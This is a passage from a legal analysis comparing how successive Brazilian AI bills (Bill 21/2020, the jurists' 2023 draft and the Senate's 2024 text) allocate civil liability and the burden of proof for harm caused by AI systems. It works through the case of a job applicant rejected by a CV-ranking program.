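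Under Article 28, a company doesn't pay if it proves that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. It also doesn't pay if the harm came solely from the victim, a third party or an event outside the risks of its business. Article 28 omits the Consumer Code's defence that the product had no defect, so in this respect the rule for high-risk systems is stricter than the Code's rule for household appliances. Article 29 keeps consumer cases under the Consumer Code.

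The explanatory memorandum in Senado Federal's final report justifies the split as consistent with the rest of the draft, where duties also grow with risk. It doesn't address the objection of the specialists who had wanted no liability chapter. There was some demand for one. A research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas complained that Bill 21/2020 did not set out responsibilities clearly, according to Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022), a draft digest of the written submissions.

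The design closely resembles a proposal that the European Parliament made in October 2020. As Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto summarise it, operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable, and operators of other systems would be presumed to be at fault. The Parliament also wanted to cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other serious harm, and to let a victim claim the whole amount from any one of several operators. The Brazilian draft has no caps, but it makes companies strictly liable only "to the extent of" their participation in the harm. This is less generous to victims and, read literally, could leave them to work out how much each company contributed. Rosenvald had argued at the hearing that the victim should be able to recover from any of the companies, which could then argue about fault among themselves.

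Mulholland had called a similar European scale of liability interesting but too early for Brazil, and Sampaio had advised waiting to see what Europe did. The European Union never enacted the Parliament's scheme, so waiting would not have given Brazil a ready model.

### Where Pinheiro stands

Pinheiro did not moderate or speak on Panel 10. Medon named five members who were following by video at that point, and Pinheiro was not one of them, though he may have joined later or watched the recording. He co-moderated another panel, but his question there was not about liability.

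Pinheiro's part in the collective draft doesn't show whether he preferred strict liability, accepted it as a compromise or had argued for leaving liability out, as three of the four specialists had advised. His signed chapter on enforcement doesn't settle this either, because someone can want a strong regulator that issues fines and still prefer cautious rules on compensating victims.

### The Senate's 2024 text

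The Senate dropped the jurists' division between strict liability and presumed fault. In the text it passed in December 2024, Article 35 keeps consumer cases under the Consumer Code, and Article 36 leaves other cases to the Civil Code and special legislation. To decide which liability rule applies, the court must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, the nature of the parties, and whether a law already sets a specific liability rule for them.

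These criteria are similar to those in Bohn Gass's rejected amendment and the 2021 open letter. The Senate also came closer to Panel 10's advice than the jurists had, by relying on existing law and not imposing one rule on very different uses.

Article 37 of the Senate's text requires the judge to shift the burden of proof to the defendant if the victim is in too weak a position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure already allows judges to do this in hard cases but doesn't require it.

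### The rejected job applicant

In the earlier example, a retail chain rejected an applicant after a program ranked her CV. If the program wrongly ranked her lower because of her postcode, the Consumer Code probably doesn't cover her claim against the retailer, because she wasn't applying as a customer. She might try to sue the software company as a bystander injured by a defective product, but it is uncertain whether that claim would succeed. The table assumes that her claim falls outside the Consumer Code.

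| | Bill 21/2020 | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must prove | Harm, its cause and probably fault | Harm and its cause | Harm, its cause and perhaps fault, unless the judge shifts the burden |
| What the companies can answer | They took reasonable care and followed good market practice | They had no part in the system, or someone or something else was the sole cause | Whatever defences the applicable rule allows |
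| Who bears the loss if nobody can show the cause | Probably the applicant | Probably the applicant | Probably the companies, if the judge shifts the burden |

Bill 21/2020 would not have decided her case by itself, because article 6 only guided later rules. She would have sued under the Civil Code, and the companies would have cited the bill's preference for fault-based liability. She would have needed evidence of fault, for instance that the software company never tested the program for bias or that the retailer ignored warnings.

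The 2023 text is much better for her on fault, because recruitment is a high-risk use and it doesn't matter how carefully the companies behaved. Cause may be harder to prove. The retailer may reply that it interviewed only five of forty applicants and would not have picked her whatever her postcode. The draft expressly reverses the burden of proof only in the sentence that presumes fault, which covers systems that are not high risk. A victim of a high-risk system has to rely on the general rules for help with proving cause, though her lawyer could at least ask for the logs and documentation that the bill requires.

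In the 2024 text, the criteria may conflict. Recruitment is still on the high-risk list, which supports strict liability. But a program that only ranks CVs for a human manager has little autonomy, which supports a fault-based rule. If the supplier persuaded the court that its program was not high risk, both criteria would weaken her claim.

The duty to shift the burden of proof could make up for much of this. If she can't find out how the program reached its ranking, the companies would have to show that the postcode made no difference, and they would lose if their records were too poor to show it. On this point she may be better off than under the jurists' draft, which looks stricter.

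If she won, a court could compensate her for the lost chance of a job, if that chance was real and serious, and could add moral damages for discrimination. An applicant who had been near the top of the list would have a much stronger claim than one near the bottom.

### More certainty or less?

Little changes for consumers between the jurists' 2023 draft and the Senate's 2024 text, since both leave them under the Consumer Code. The Senate's text is less predictable for everyone else, because a company has to guess how a court will weigh autonomy against risk. Under the jurists' draft, a company could tell which liability rule it faced by checking the high-risk list, unless the authority reclassified its system.

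According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Mulholland told the commission that scholars had developed the Civil Code's general clause on risky activities extensively but that courts had rarely applied it. She made this point in arguing for relying on existing law, but it is a reason to doubt that existing law gives clear answers. Because the preliminary assessment is now generally optional, a court may also have to judge a system's degree of risk without any earlier record of how the company classified it.

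The Senate's approach has the advantage of letting courts treat a surgical robot and a film recommendation differently without waiting for Congress to amend a list. It also avoids imposing strict liability for a harmless system just because the system belongs to a listed sector. But companies face years of litigation before they know which liability rules apply to them. Victims face the same delay, though they can rely on the rule on proof in the meantime.

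The deputies could combine the two approaches by restoring strict liability for high-risk systems, keeping the Senate's duty to shift the burden of proof, and stating that a victim may claim the full amount from either the supplier or the operator. Victims would then know whom to sue and what they had to show, and the supplier and operator could divide the cost by contract. The main objection would be the cost to small suppliers, which insurance could spread if insurers offered it at a reasonable price.
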